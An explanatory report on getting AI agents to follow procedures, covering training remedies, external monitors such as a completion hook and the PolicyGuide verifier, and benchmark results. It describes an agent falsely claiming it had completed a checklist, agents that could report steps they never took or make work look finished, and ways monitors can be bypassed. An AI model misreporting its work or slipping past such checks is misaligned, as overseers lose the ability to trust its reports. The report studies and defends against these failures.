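In an example from Pres and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B states that it won't respond to requests that invoke discriminatory stereotypes, but when a user asks for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it writes one. Behaviour training removes the mismatch by making the model refuse, while explanation training relaxes the stated rule so that it correctly predicts that the model will comply.

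The relaxed rule helps an auditor but doesn't change the model's behaviour. If developers train the stated standard and the behaviour together, the model can also make the two match partly by lowering the standard. Pres and colleagues therefore note that improving behaviour may require keeping the stated principles from drifting. For working methods, a developer would probably want to choose a good procedure first, then train only the behaviour to match it.

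The method may not carry over easily to long jobs, because a refusal is visible in one reply, whereas a procedure is spread over many tool calls. If the scorer saw only the final message, behaviour training could reward an agent for reporting the right steps without taking them, which is Shin's problem again, so the scorer would also need to see the log.

### Supervision from outside the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still use other software to monitor what it does. How well this works depends on what the software accepts as proof. Greenblatt used a hook that let an agent finish only after it wrote a sentence stating that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. The checklist helped, and the agent followed it poorly without the hook, but sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to do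 more harm than good, because the model spent too much time on unproductive steps.

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) present a customer service system that relies much less on the agent's own claims. They tested it on τ²-bench, the same set of simulated airline, retail and telecom companies that Sharma and colleagues used.

#### How PolicyGuide works

Before any customer arrives, a language model turns the company's written policy into a workflow graph. Each point in the graph is a step, such as identifying the customer, looking up a booking, asking for confirmation or changing a record. Each step has a condition that shows when it is complete, and links to the steps that may follow. The researchers checked the finished graphs against the policies but did not edit the graphs.

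A second model, the verifier, runs before the agent answers each customer message. For every open request, it starts from the last recorded position in the graph and moves forward until it reaches a step whose condition the conversation doesn't meet. It then instructs the agent to take that step. Eligibility facts count only if a tool result confirms them, while the customer's messages are enough to establish consent. Ordinary code stores the position, so neither model has to track it.

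If the agent tries to change a record too early, PolicyGuide removes the call before it runs and has the verifier issue a correction. It does this only once per customer message, so if the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call, the call will run. PolicyGuide therefore steers the agent more than it strictly enforces the policy.

Kang and colleagues explain why checking an agent only before it makes a change is too late. A telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and confirm that it worked, all without changing a company record. If the agent skips the diagnosis, a check that runs only before changes may never run. They prove that an ideal verifier can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if the verifier runs at every point where the agent could first go wrong.

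#### What it changed

The researchers ran every task four times with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four runs. PolicyGuard is an earlier system that checks only proposed changes.

| Company | No guide | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

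PolicyGuide's large gain is in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. It made almost no difference in retail, and in the airline tasks PolicyGuard was better at preventing forbidden changes. The benefit of PolicyGuide therefore seems to depend heavily on whether a task's steps must follow a fixed order.

Kang and colleagues also tested what each part of the system contributed by removing parts. The unguided agent succeeded in all four runs on 25% of 40 telecom tasks. Putting the graph into the agent's own instructions, with no verifier, raised this to 32.5%. Adding a verifier that had the written policy but no graph raised it to 35%. With both the graph and a verifier, the rate was 67.5%. In retail, an agent that had to follow the graph by itself did worse than one without it (35% compared with 57.5%).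 Giving an agent a detailed procedure, as the manager did with her context file, was much less effective here than having a separate verifier track the agent's place in it.

These scores measure the outcome, and an agent can reach the right outcome after skipping a step. The researchers therefore also checked telecom logs to see whether agents followed the procedure, and PolicyGuide had the strongest compliance of the systems they compared.

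The method needs an extra model call before each reply, and the verifier can misjudge whether a step is complete. The evidence also comes from simulated customers. The main limitation is that somebody has to know the right procedure in advance, which is easier for a refund than for an unfamiliar fault in a large program.

### Choosing between the remedies

Reminders are the easiest remedy, and they have changed agents' results more reliably than their procedure. They had a mixed effect on Liu and colleagues' agents. When Chen and colleagues reminded blocked agents, more of them asked for help, but they were no more careful about verifying their work afterwards. A reminder is worth trying, but it is not a good reason for a manager to stop checking their work.

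Training has changed models' individual choices and their descriptions of their own behaviour. It made Gemma 2 try more buttons, and Self-CTRL brought a model's refusals and its account of them closer together. If training worked as well for procedures, its great advantage would be that agents carried good habits into jobs without a written workflow. So far, though, the direct evidence on multi-step procedures is Shin's small pilot, in which the models learned to pick the right tool but still didn't finish the job.

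External guidance has the strongest evidence for changing a whole procedure, and it can be used without knowing why the agent skips steps. In the migration, the manager could have the harness run the test itself after each move and mark a table as done only if it passes. That would prevent the agent from leaving the invoices untested, whether it had forgotten the rule, kept to an old habit or learned to make its work look finished. But if the test compared only row counts and totals, a table would still pass even if every invoice belonged to the wrong customer.
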